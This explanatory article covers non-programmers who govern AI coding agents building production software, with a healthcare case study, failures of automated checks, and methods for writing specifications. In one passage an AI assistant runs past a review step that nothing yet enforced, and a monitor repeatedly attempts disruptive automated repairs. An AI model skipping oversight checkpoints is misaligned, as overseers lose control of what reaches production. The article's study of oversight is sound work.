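# Non-programmers directing AI to build production software: what the role requires and where its limits lie

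## Who the governor is and how an AI agent builds software

Since about 2025, people who cannot program have been able to build working software by telling an AI system in ordinary language what they want. Some of them now run businesses on that software. A hypothetical example is the owner of a small party tent rental firm whose customers book and pay through a website that an AI wrote on her instructions. She has never written code and would understand almost nothing in the site's files. She describes each new feature, tells the AI what it must never do, chooses between the designs it proposes, tries the result on a private copy of the site and decides whether it goes live.

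She is that software's governor, a person without programming skills who has authority over it while an AI writes it. She first states the intent, meaning what the software should do and for whom. She also sets constraints, such as a rule that one customer must never see another's address. Before the AI builds anything large, she approves or rejects the design, and once it has built something, she judges whether the result is acceptable. Nothing reaches customers until she approves its release.

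The word "governor" has no settled meaning in software. Laycock (2026), in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, uses it for experienced engineers, who oversee what non-engineers build with AI. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, also describes governing as the engineer's new job, now that AI does more of the coding. Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, has large enterprises in mind, where an engineer is usually available. A small firm may have no engineer, in which case the owner makes the final decisions, whatever her skills. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, document a healthcare platform where this was the case.

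### One request, from prompt to production

The tent-rental owner might type, "Customers should be able to cancel a booking online until 48 hours before delivery and get their deposit back." This prompt goes to a coding agent, an AI model running in a loop. As Ferris and Bonilla describe it, the model proposes an action, a surrounding program (the harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until the task ends. An action may be opening a file, changing a few lines or running a command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which one prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred.

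The agent first reads the repository, the folder that holds the software's code and a record of every past change. From the code, it can also work out the structure of the database, where the live site stores its customer, booking and payment records.

The agent then writes a plan, which has to settle details the owner never mentioned, such as whether a canceled booking is deleted from the database or kept and marked as canceled, and whether the refund goes out immediately or waits for someone in the office. An owner who thinks of her tax records will want the booking kept, and she can see why without knowing how to code. Some of the professional developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) have the agent interview them for missing details before they let it start.

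Approving an agent's plan can give a person little control over the work. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by AI. According to its appendix, the human approved both of the agent's plans and answered eight multiple-choice questions, choosing the option the agent recommended in seven of them. Some of the human's prompts use a programmer's vocabulary, so the agreement need not have come from ignorance, and the recommendations may simply have been good. It is harder to tell whether a governor who approves a plan has thought it through or is just going along with the agent.

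After approval, the agent writes and tests the code, and the owner sees little of this work. The code adds a cancel button, a 48-hour check, and an instruction to the payment service. The site's existing login establishes who a visitor is, and its access rights determine what that visitor may see or change. If the agent leaves out the access check on the new button, any logged-in customer might be able to cancel anyone else's booking, and the page would still look normal. The agent also writes and runs tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. When a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try again.

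She can see the change on staging, a private copy of the site with invented bookings. There she cancels one test booking 49 hours ahead and another 47 hours ahead, and checks whether the refund appears. In the workflow that Ferris and Bonilla document, a second agent with no access to the first one's conversation reviews each change before it reaches staging. If the owner is satisfied with her test, she approves the release, and the change moves to production, the live system with real customers and money. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), a framework for regulated industries, makes it a principle that the agent that wrote the code cannot also approve moving it to production. Under that principle, approval at the tent firm falls to the owner.

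If the new feature doesn't work properly, the agent can usually restore the previous code from the repository within minutes, but this does not recover lost data. If the faulty version deleted a hundred bookings before anyone noticed, only a backup (a separate copy of the database) can bring them back, and only if it is recent and complete enough to restore.

In the Anthropic sessions, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages are rough because they rely on an AI classifier to attribute each decision. Many of the users were professional programmers, so a governor presumably makes an even smaller share of the execution decisions.

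### Vibe coding, no-code tools and hired developers

The best-known name for building software by conversation is vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025 for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) adopts a boundary that the programmer Simon Willison drew a month after Karpathy's post. Under it, someone who has reviewed, tested and understood the code is not vibe coding, even if an AI wrote every line. Usage remains looser. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and found disagreement over how much code review the practice involves. Its minimum definition requires only that a person steer an AI in natural language while the AI writes and revises the code. A stricter version adds that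 the person reads little or none of the code and judges it mainly by how it behaves.

A governor cannot read the code, so she necessarily meets the stricter version's first condition. Her work around the code sets her apart: standing rules, approval of designs, checks that go beyond trying a page, and a deliberate decision to release. Karpathy was writing about throwaway weekend projects, where a bug harms nobody, whereas the tent firm holds customers' deposits.

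Some professional engineers also leave code unread. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses StrongDM, a maker of security software, where three engineers described a "software factory" in which agents write, test and ship the product and no human reviews the code. An engineer writing for the technical publisher O'Reilly describes a similar approach to a codebase of perhaps a hundred thousand lines, but insists that this is different from being a vibe coder: "I'm someone who could write the code". That seems the right distinction. When something goes wrong, these engineers can inspect the code themselves, while the governor must get her evidence some other way.

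No-code tools let people assemble an application from ready-made forms, tables and buttons, usually by dragging them into place. The vendor's programmers wrote those parts, and the user can build only what the parts allow. A coding agent doesn't have this limit, but its user loses the protection of parts that the vendor has tested on thousands of other customers. Browser-based app builders such as Lovable and Replit are in between. The user types a description, and the service generates a complete web application and runs it at a web address.

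The role most resembles that of a client who commissions human developers. Clients who cannot read code have always said what they wanted, approved designs, and accepted or refused the finished work. An AI agent differs from a human developer in three ways.

AI agents can help produce software faster than any client could follow. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examined the Craft suite, a set of twelve open-source applications that imitate products such as Photoshop and Excel. In twelve days of public development, agents and many human contributors brought the suite to 2.6 million lines of code, a pace that few engineers could follow either.

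The agent also follows almost any instruction. Each application in the Craft suite includes a file with instructions for agents to work on their own and ask a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords. An agent may raise concerns and will refuse some plainly harmful requests, but it will usually build an unwise design if the governor insists, whereas a good contractor would argue or walk away.

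The agent also cannot be held responsible for anything, because nobody can sue it, fire it or hold it to a contract. According to Kang, regulated firms are therefore responsible for the code they run, whoever or whatever wrote it. In *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which agents draft software designs, a human becomes responsible for a design when they sign it. The signers are software architects, who can check the designs they sign.

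### From spreadsheets to agents

People have long wanted to make programming possible for those who haven't learned how. Ferris and Bonilla compare coding agents to FORTRAN, the 1950s language that widened access to programming by replacing much hand-written machine code with automatic translation by a compiler. They note that the comparison fails where a FORTRAN compiler receives an exact statement of what to compute, while a coding agent has to infer what a vague request means.

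Spreadsheets reached far more people. VisiCalc brought them to personal computers in 1979, and accountants, scientists and shopkeepers have since written vast numbers of formulas without thinking of themselves as programmers. Later, companies began using the term "citizen developers" for employees outside the IT department who build applications for their own work, mostly with no-code tools. IMD, a Swiss business school, warns firms against an "unsupervised free-for-all" with either no-code tools or vibe coding. It recommends approval procedures for what business users build, with security and regulatory specialists assessing the risks.

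AI coding tools began as aids for programmers. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next lines of code inside the programmer's editor. Michels and colleagues date the shift to agents that take on a whole task to 2024 and 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), Claude Code and its sister product Cowork were the first such tools to attract non-coders at scale.

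A person who writes a spreadsheet formula can reread it in the same cell as its result. The owner loses this ability when she directs an agent. She can read her own sentence about cancellations, but not the program that carries it out.

### How many people build this way

Nobody has counted governors, and the available figures come mostly from companies with a product to sell. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that its coding agent Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About 20 percent of them, or roughly a million people, were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast. But they used Codex mainly for work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, and building small tools was one of several uses.

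Lovable says that 80 percent of the people building on its platform are non-technical, though The Next Web notes that this figure is self-reported and unaudited. TechNode (2026), also citing the company, reported that by August 2026 users had created more than 60 million projects since November 2024, and that applications built with Lovable drew more than 900 million visits a month. That averages about 15 monthly visits per project, but traffic is never spread evenly, so a small share of the projects probably has real users and most have next to none. Siddeeq and colleagues found a compatible pattern in the literature, with more reports of prototyping than of production use.

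Some organizations appear to be acting on this new possibility. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32 percent of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. That figure does not distinguish non-programmers from in-house engineers or show how well the resulting tools worked.

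### What agents can do in late 2026

The benchmark closest to a governor's situation is Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026). A model has to build a complete web application from a non-technical description less than a page long. Another AI agent then clicks through the application to run 20 to 60 tests. On 3 December 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, passed 83.5 percent of the tests on average, at about $22 and 41 minutes per application. When Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) published the benchmark in March, the best model reached 61.8 percent. The two scores are not directly comparable, because since November a test counts as passed only if every step succeeds, whereas 90 percent of the steps used to be enough. This change lowered scores for all models, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two scores.

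A score of 83.5 percent is an average over features, not the share of applications that work, and no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. The test conditions are also easier than those a governor faces. Product managers and engineers went over each description several times to make it clear, and the models start with a database, a login service and a test version of a payment service already in place. Malo and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not measure security or continued operation.

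Agents can also be measured by the length of the tasks they can finish, in terms of the time a skilled human would need. Using data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Malo and colleagues calculate that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, for tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time. For the strongest model in the series, from April 2026, the estimated length was 17.4 hours, slightly beyond the range that METR considers reliable. At an 80 percent success rate, it was 3.1 hours. A governor should care more about the second number, because they may not notice a failure. Stronger models have come out since the series ended. Users already delegate work on this scale. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6 percent of a sample of individual Codex users had handed over at least one job that an AI model estimated would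 take a person more than eight hours.

The Anthropic data are somewhat encouraging for non-programmers. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached a verified success in 34 percent and everyone else in 29 percent, where "verified" requires hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. However, Anthropic inferred occupations from the transcripts, and some of the accountants and managers may know how to code. The company also could not see what happened to the code afterwards, including whether anyone used it. A large body of working code can still be far from a dependable product. The Craft suite's own developers label nine of its twelve applications alpha and three pre-alpha, and they rate the median application 50 percent ready for real work.

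## A healthcare platform governed by someone who does not program

The best-documented case so far of a non-programmer governing production software comes from a healthcare practice. Ferris and Bonilla report that the woman in charge, whom they call "the operator", had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built the platform herself. Coding agents wrote it under her direction. The platform supports scheduling, payroll and note-taking, and it also handles access rights, backups and audits. US health-privacy law applied to all of this, but the study did not assess compliance.

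Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and went through six months of project records, including decision logs, audit reports, incident records and inventories of checks. They used this material to reconstruct how the work had been organized, comparing her account with the records where they could. They wanted to know where human control remained once agents did the building and most of the reviewing, and what the checks contributed. For the second question they selected incidents in which a check had given incomplete or misleading evidence, so the study provides a good deal of detail on how checks fail but very little evidence of how often they succeed.

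The workflow developed by trial and error over the life of the project rather than from an advance design. New checks and review practices were added as failures exposed weaknesses.

### From a request to a release

The coding agent kept no memory between sessions, so it began each one by reading the project rulebook, the current lists of tasks and known issues, and a set of "skill files", which are written instructions for recurring procedures. The operator said this was how "the lessons and unfinished work stick" from one session to the next.

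Experienced engineers have developed much the same habit. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application whose developer had a software-engineering background but wrote none of the code by hand. When she spread a large reorganization of the code over several sessions, each session ended with a hand-off note listing the work done, the exact next step, the open decisions and the constraints that still applied. Weber and her co-authors think that without these notes, the five phases of the reorganization would have become five unrelated changes.

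Once the agent had caught up, the operator described the feature she wanted. The agent proposed an approach, and she approved or revised it before implementation began. The paper does not record how often she asked for revisions.

The agent then wrote the code, and the change went through the project's tests. The separate reviewing agent examined it without having seen the first agent's conversation. If the change passed review, it went to staging, where the operator tried the new page or procedure herself. It reached production only when she explicitly approved it.

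When someone confirmed a problem, the operator required the agent to fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere in the code, and write down any lesson worth keeping. Where it made sense, the agent also added a regression test, which fails if the same fault comes back. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told the interviewers, and her workflow included deliberately recreating particular failures to see whether the matching tests would catch them.

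### Audits and a council of models

A review of one change can miss a problem that spans several parts of a system, or one that has been there for months. The operator could commission wider audits, in which newly started agents, also without access to the development conversation, inspected larger parts of the platform and its records. Anything they found went through the same process of repair, testing and recording lessons.

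Ferris and Bonilla call the result a human-led "meta-agent" system. Their paper appears in the 2026 NeurIPS workshop *Managing Agents that Manage Agents*, which uses "meta-agents" to mean systems that build, optimize and supervise other agents. Here, one agent wrote code, others supervised and reviewed its work, and a person with less technical knowledge than any of them made the final decisions.

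A software engineering professor who tried agent-run audits on a larger project ended up replacing them. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) follows the 12 weeks he spent directing agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. He inspected almost none of the 420,000 lines of production code. At first he had an "agent audit crew" check that each part of the system stayed within its proper boundaries. As the code grew, a full audit became too large for an agent to take in at once. The audits were expensive, their results varied, and the structure of the code drifted. He concluded that the architecture needed a formal description that a program could check, and he replaced the crew, section by section, with automatic analyses.

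Both projects turned failures into lasting checks, but the professor's solution depended on recognizing what kind of problem he had, and he had sixteen years of experience in industry and research to draw on. The operator probably could not have made that diagnosis unless an agent had suggested it, and she would then have had to judge whether the suggestion was right.

For difficult decisions she also consulted a council of models from several providers. Each model received the same brief and, without seeing the others' responses, gave a recommendation, its reasons and the risks. She then made the decision herself. Anthropic's Claude models did all the building, review and auditing, so the reviewers may have shared the builder's blind spots. The council added Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. If the models disagreed, she would at least know that the question was open. Agreement is weaker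 evidence than it looks, because if the brief leaves out an important fact, every answer will probably miss it.

### What she delegated and what she kept

The operator delegated the implementation and much of the technical review, but she kept control of which lessons persisted and what entered production. Agents could propose lessons at the end of a session, and only those she approved were stored for later sessions. Because the agents reread the stored lessons every session, a bad one, such as advice to skip a slow test of access rights, would affect all later work.

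She also used the system's architecture and its file and folder permissions to keep the coding agents from accessing production data. They could still work with the repository, test data and staging. Unlike her approvals, this limit did not depend on her paying attention.

Ferris and Bonilla relate this division of labor to a distinction in *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), a paper about the automated pipelines that test and release software. An agent that writes a fix or reruns a test has data-plane authority. Control-plane authority is the power to change the pipeline itself, including its approval steps and release rules. None of the publicly documented systems that Barnes and colleagues examined let an agent change the pipeline without human approval, so the operator's arrangement was in line with what large software companies do. Barnes and colleagues also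 warn that people can lose authority through small extensions of what agents may do, each reasonable on its own.

Her release decision is an example of what *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls a checkpoint, a pause at a fixed step regardless of the agent's confidence. A checkpoint is useful only if the agent stops at it. In the exam-grading project, the assistant ran past a new review step that nothing yet enforced, and only five of the 39 code changes recorded that day came with the required specification. The developer then installed a guard that stopped the assistant from writing to the main version of the code, after which 22 of 27 changes had a specification. Ferris and Bonilla say that changes reached production only with the operator's approval, but they don't say what would have stopped an agent from releasing one without it.

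### What she could see and what she had to take on trust

The study's most useful idea is the distinction between outcomes the operator could inspect directly and outcomes she knew about only through software-generated evidence. She could check whether a scheduling page allowed two appointments in the same slot by trying to book them on staging. But to know whether a backup was usable or an audit had covered everything, she relied on a monitor, a report or an agent's summary, and the software behind each of these could itself be wrong.

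Which group something falls into has little to do with how difficult it is to program. A complicated calendar may be easy to judge by using it, while one wrong setting in a backup program can go unnoticed until somebody needs the backup. Some properties belong partly to both groups. The operator could log in as a receptionist and confirm that the payroll page was blocked, but she could not try every route a request might take to the payroll records.

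According to Ferris and Bonilla, staging worked well for behavior she could observe, and the clearest failures involved backups, audits, monitoring and automated recovery. Their method may explain part of this contrast, because they were looking for checks that had misled her, and such checks matter most where she had nothing else to go on. But other projects also support having a person look at the running software. Weber and colleagues report that a human at the screen of the exam-grading application found that changes to one exam showed up in another, a defect that several hundred passing tests had missed.

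The nearest comparable case in healthcare relied almost entirely on direct inspection. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang, Beaudry and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital physicist with no web-development experience used Claude Code to replace an outdated program for tracking radioactive seeds, which doctors implant to treat tumors. The physicist approved a plain-language plan for each feature and then tested the result by hand. The work took about 13 hours and 115 prompts. Five users gave the new application a median usability score of 95 out of 100, against 32.5 for the old one.

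The application had no automated tests, and no outside engineer reviewed the code. This matters less for most features, because a physicist who enters a batch of seeds can see whether it appears correctly in the inventory. But the requirements also included a tamper-resistant log of every operation. Someone testing by hand can confirm that the log contains the operations they just performed, but not that it never misses one or that nobody could alter it from outside the application. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the software's long-term correctness and security have not been established, and they advise against extending their results to physics-critical work such as calculating radiation doses.

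### How the checks failed

The healthcare platform had many more checks than the seed inventory, and some of them gave false reassurance. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place, but not that they had produced a usable backup. The paper does not list the steps, but a typical one would be a backup program starting on schedule, which can happen every night even if the file it produces is empty.

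A better test is to restore the backup into an empty database and look for yesterday's appointments. But the coding agents had access to staging, so restoring the backup there would have exposed the real records that the operator had kept from them.

Experts also end up with checks that measure the wrong thing. Users of the professor's accessibility system reported documents that passed the standard accessibility checkers but no longer conveyed the same meaning. In response, he built his own checks from the accessibility standard, which requires knowing how such a check should work.

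In another failure on the healthcare platform, an audit stopped running without producing an error. To someone who hears only about problems, an audit that didn't run looks the same as one that found nothing wrong.

Missing results also distorted a report of the share of checks passed, because it counted only the checks that had returned a result. Suppose a platform has 50 checks, ten crash before reporting, and 38 of the other 40 pass. The report would show a pass rate of 95 percent, although only 76 percent of all the checks passed. The reported rate would even rise if a fault in the platform made a check crash instead of returning a failure.

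The most consequential incident involved a monitor that could act on its own findings. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automated repair, which disrupted the platform. Safin and Balta distinguish how much a system does without human involvement from how much it can affect. They argue that a system that acts with less human involvement should usually be able to affect less, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. By their reasoning, a monitor can safely run by itself if it can only read, but this one could also intervene. The operator's control over releases presumably did not help, since approving the monitor once would have allowed every repair it attempted later.

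Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents, each of which can be phrased as a question about any check. The second column below adds an example of what a governor could ask to see.

| Question about the check | Evidence a governor could ask for |
|---|---|
| Does it observe the intended outcome, or only a convenient substitute? | A backup restored and opened |
| Is there evidence that it actually ran? | The time of the last completed run |
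| Do missing or empty results stay visible? | The number of checks expected, next to the number that reported |
| Is its authority limited enough that a wrong result can't immediately cause harm? | A list of everything it may change without asking |

A governor can ask these questions without reading code, but most of the answers would come from software. A program records the time of the last run, and an agent would probably compile the list of permissions. The restored backup is better evidence because the governor can look at it herself. Ferris and Bonilla similarly write that adding another reviewing agent moved part of the oversight problem instead of removing it, because the operator then had to judge what that agent had observed and what conclusions its verdict could support.

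### Comparing the checks with outside security lists

The platform's checks had accumulated through incidents and critical reviews, so they may have left gaps. Ferris and Bonilla compared them with four outside references that had not been used to develop them. Two were top-ten lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, one for web applications and one for the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The others were a list of 25 dangerous software weaknesses from the research organization MITRE and the relevant provisions of the HIPAA Security Rule, the US regulation on protecting electronic health information. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82.1 percent.

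That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it is unclear how much of it is due to her, because the lists are public and the models she worked with may well have been trained on them.

The percentage is also a coarse measure. The paper does not explain how much of a category a check had to address before the category counted as covered, and the categories differ greatly in size. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) groups 248 weaknesses into ten categories, with 40 in broken access control alone. OWASP describes the top ten as primarily an awareness document and, as a testing standard, "the bare minimum". Its guidance on the 2021 edition noted that insecure design, a category still on the 2025 list, is beyond the scope of most forms of testing.

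The items also differ in relevance. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) includes several errors in handling computer memory, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it. Most web applications use programming languages that largely prevent such errors, so a missing check for one of them might not matter. Missing authorization, where software fails to check whether a user is allowed to do what they request, is fourth on the same list. A gap there could expose patients' records. The paper does not name the 15 uncovered items, and the percentage counts harmless and dangerous gaps equally.

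More importantly, the comparison counted which checks existed and did not measure how well they worked. This is a major limitation because one of the project's audits had already stopped without anyone being told. Ferris and Bonilla say that the figure does not establish that the platform as a whole is secure.

### How far one case can be trusted

The study covers one operator, one platform and a workflow that kept changing. Ferris and Bonilla note that their interpretation may be too favorable because the operator had helped create both the system and the process for governing it. They tried to reduce this risk by checking the interviews against the records and concentrating on concrete failures. The evidence is still observational and does not show that the workflow led to fewer defects, that the platform was secure or complied with the law, or that the same approach would be enough for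 someone else.

The paper also does not report how many faults the reviewing agent caught before staging, or how often the council changed the operator's mind, so readers cannot tell which parts of the workflow were worth the effort. There is probably a selection effect as well, since a non-programmer who gave up, or whose platform collapsed, would be less likely to appear in a case study.

Weber and colleagues, looking back on the exam-grading project, suspect that a domain expert without an engineering background might have been blocked, or might have shipped something broken or insecure. The healthcare platform is a counterexample to the first worry, since its operator got software into production and kept developing it. The study provides much less evidence about the second, because it does not report that an outside engineer examined the platform.

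*The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) would not have allowed her to proceed alone. It sorts healthcare software built by vibe coding into four levels of risk and places any tool that handles identifiable patient information in at least the second-highest. At that level, it requires joint development with software engineers, formal testing, and named clinical and engineering owners. The framework is a proposal based on existing research and theory, and nobody has yet tested whether following it makes software safer, but the operator's experience does not refute it. An independent engineer could provide better evidence by examining the 15 items her checks missed and testing whether the checks for the other 69 work.

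## Saying what the software should do

The operator of the healthcare platform began each new feature by describing what she wanted. A smaller case makes it easier to see how much such a description has to contain. Suppose a clinic manager who cannot program asks a coding agent for an app where "patients can see their appointments". Everyone at the clinic would understand the sentence, but it leaves a lot undecided:

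- Who else can see an appointment? A parent, a carer, every receptionist?
- If a husband and wife registered with the same email address, does each of them see both people's appointments?
- Does a canceled appointment disappear from the list or stay there, marked as canceled?
- Can anyone delete an appointment for good?
- If a patient is traveling in another time zone and has a phone consultation at 10:00, which 10:00 does the app show?

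The agent decides whatever the manager's request leaves open, as with the tent firm's cancellations. Researchers call a request underspecified when several programs that behave differently would all satisfy it.

Marron (2026) notes in *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* that agents can often infer missing information, but that they assume the wrong thing in a long tail of situations. One of Marron's examples is a command that makes a program wait for a "duration" given as a plain number, which could mean seconds or milliseconds.

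The finished software doesn't show where the agent guessed. If it looks patients up by email address and merges the appointments of a couple who share one, the page will look as tidy as a correct one, and a manager who tests it with a single invented patient won't notice the mistake.

An agent given the same vague request several times can write programs that all behave the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested three models from 2025 on small programming exercises that other researchers had deliberately made vague. Each model wrote ten programs per exercise. In the collection of exercises with the clearest results, all ten programs behaved identically for 50 to 73 percent of the vague exercises, and for 23 to 55 percent all ten implemented the same wrong reading. Newer models may guess better, but a consistent answer is still poor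 evidence that the request was clear.

The agent's own tests can miss the problem too. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had three models write 600 sets of tests for 40 short requests, each with one decision deliberately left open. In 42.7 percent of the sets, every test would have given the same result whichever way the decision went.

### What a usable specification contains

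A specification is a statement of what the software must do and must not do. It can be in ordinary language, and for an app of this size it fits on a page. The clinic manager's might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the clinic app |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Patients can check when and where their appointments are without phoning the clinic. |
| Users | Patients, parents of patients under 12, and receptionists. |
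| Permitted actions | Patients see their own future appointments and those from the past year. Parents see the same for a child under 12, once a receptionist has confirmed the relationship. Receptionists see and edit all appointments. |
| Forbidden actions | Apart from these parents, no patient sees anyone else's appointments, even if two people share an email address. Nobody can delete an appointment. A canceled one stays on the list, marked as canceled. |
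| Examples with expected results | Ana and Luis share an email address. Ana has an appointment on March 3 and Luis has one on March 5. When Ana logs in, she sees only March 3. A patient traveling in London sees a 10:00 phone consultation as "10:00 Chicago time". |
| Behavior on failure | If the app can't load the appointments, it shows an error message and the clinic's phone number, never an empty list. |
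| Out of scope | Booking, changing or canceling online; payments; test results. |

The manager can forbid the result she doesn't want without knowing that looking patients up by email address is a common shortcut. The agent then has to find another way to tell Ana and Luis apart. The entry on failure likewise rules out an empty list, which is worse than an error because a patient who sees it will conclude that she has no appointment. The manager can also try the examples herself on staging.

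Listing what is out of scope keeps the agent from adding features that require new decisions. If the agent added a "Cancel" button that nobody asked for, someone would have to decide how late a patient may cancel.

No specification settles every decision, and Marron points out that full formal specifications, written in a mathematical language that leaves nothing to interpretation, are often as large and complex as the code itself. A governor therefore has to choose which decisions to make in advance. It is sensible to choose those where a wrong guess could harm someone or would be hard to undo, and to leave others, such as page layout, to the agent.

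### How much a fuller specification helps

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) is the best experiment on this question, but its participants could program. All 72 had taken courses in writing software requirements. Each used ChatGPT-4o, by now an old model, to write one small Python program, such as a function that suggests free meeting slots. A third could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer template that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behavior, unusual cases and how to choose between equally valid results.

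Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Programs built without a specification failed an average of 21.5 tests. The light template reduced this only to 19.7, but the longer one reduced it to 11.4. The groups differed clearly in the main analysis, but in a second statistical model the effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

All three groups received the same short task description, so the longer template gave nobody extra information. It made people decide things they would otherwise have left to the model. The hidden tests reflected the researchers' view of how such a program should behave, which participants partly had to guess. This may be one reason only one of the 72 programs passed every test. A governor is in a better position because she decides what counts as correct.

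The longer template also affected people's confidence. Those without a specification overestimated their program's test results by about 23 percentage points, while those with the longer template underestimated theirs by about 22. Underestimating is probably the safer error for someone who cannot check the code.

It is less clear which parts of the template helped. Stating rules that must always hold and behavior that is forbidden was associated with better results, while including acceptance criteria, a form of example, was associated with worse ones. But the light template asked for acceptance criteria and the longer one, as printed in the paper, did not, so this may only reflect the difference between the two groups and is not a good reason to leave examples out.

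Participants' self-reported Python skill did not explain the benefit of the longer template. That is encouraging for governors, but everyone in the experiment had some programming background.

### Letting the agent ask questions

The manager can have the agent ask her questions instead of trying to think of everything herself. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client until it was ready, and then built the software without further help. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every acceptance test.

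OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna solved 6 percent of the tasks without asking any questions and 49 percent when it asked them. Asking made up for only part of the missing information, since the model solved 75 percent when it had the complete requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, solved 67 percent with questions.

All the participants were AI models. The one acting as the client had the complete requirements, and a third model checked the client's replies for accuracy. A real clinic manager may never have thought about shared email addresses until the agent brings them up, and she may answer carelessly. Even when the client had fully explained the initially hidden requirements, the agents later described between 2.8 and 6.4 percent of them incorrectly.

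An agent can ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters*, a 2026 study that also used a simulated user, found that performance often leveled off or fell as agents asked more, while the burden on the user grew. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method in which the agent lists a broad set of possible questions, keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves, and asks only as many as a fixed limit allows. At the clinic, the agent would keep the question of whether a parent can see a teenager's appointments, but would probably drop the question of how many patients prefer the app to the phone.

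Some systems write several draft programs and, if the drafts behave differently, ask the user about the difference. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguous exercises. Asking questions raised the share of correct programs from 36 to 51 percent, still far below the 76 percent the model reached with the original wording. In 23 percent of the exercises, the system returned a wrong program without asking because all the drafts had made the same mistake. For example, if every draft merges Ana's and Luis's appointments, the system doesn't ask the manager whether to keep them separate.

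A simpler approach is to have an agent list what the request leaves open before anyone builds anything. Mitsui compared this with a review of the finished work. When a model examined the requirement, it named the open decision in all 30 reviews. When it examined the specification, tests and code together for departures from the intent, it named the decision in only 4 of 30. The requirement reviews also produced longer lists, with a median of seven open points each, and only about one point in six concerned the decision Mitsui was looking for. The manager would have to work out which points matter.

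### Choosing between results

A list of open points is still abstract, and a non-programmer may find it easier to look at a concrete case and pick the right outcome. Mitsui describes an earlier system, TiCoder, that works roughly this way. It generates several candidate programs, finds a test that some pass and others fail, and asks the user to accept or reject the test's expected result. It then discards the programs that fail the accepted tests.

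An example clarifies a requirement only when the possible readings would produce different results. "Ana logs in and sees her appointment on March 3" is true whether or not the app also shows her Luis's appointment. Only a case in which Luis also has an appointment can separate the two readings.

Mitsui's own method checks for this before involving the person. A model first identifies a point that the request leaves open, then writes two throwaway programs that handle it differently and looks for an input on which their results differ. The person sees the input and both results, and picks one of the results. For a function that computes the volume of a sphere, the input might be a radius of −2, and the person would choose between an error message and a volume of −33.51. Mitsui calls the record of the open point, the input and the chosen result a decision pin. It serves as both an instruction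 to the agent and a test of what the agent builds.

For the clinic, the open question would be whether people who share an email address also share an appointment list. The manager would see that Ana gets both appointments under one reading and only her own under the other, and would choose the second. If a later change merges the lists again, the test of that choice fails.

In experiments with two models on the 40 requests, the method produced a usable pin for the intended decision in 85 percent of cases with one model and 90 percent with the other. Mitsui then gave the models pins as instructions on tasks where they would otherwise have decided differently, and all 210 resulting programs returned the chosen result for the pinned input. An ordinary sentence worked just as well if it stated exactly which cases it covered, so the practical advantage of a pin is that it is already a test.

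Mitsui did not test the method on people. The benchmark fixed the decisions in advance, so its results don't show whether a non-programmer would choose well or how tiring the choices would become. Each request was also for a single function with one decision deliberately left open, while an app contains many decisions that can affect one another. Still, the person's task looks manageable without code, since it only involves comparing two results.

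### What an authoring tool added to teachers' requests

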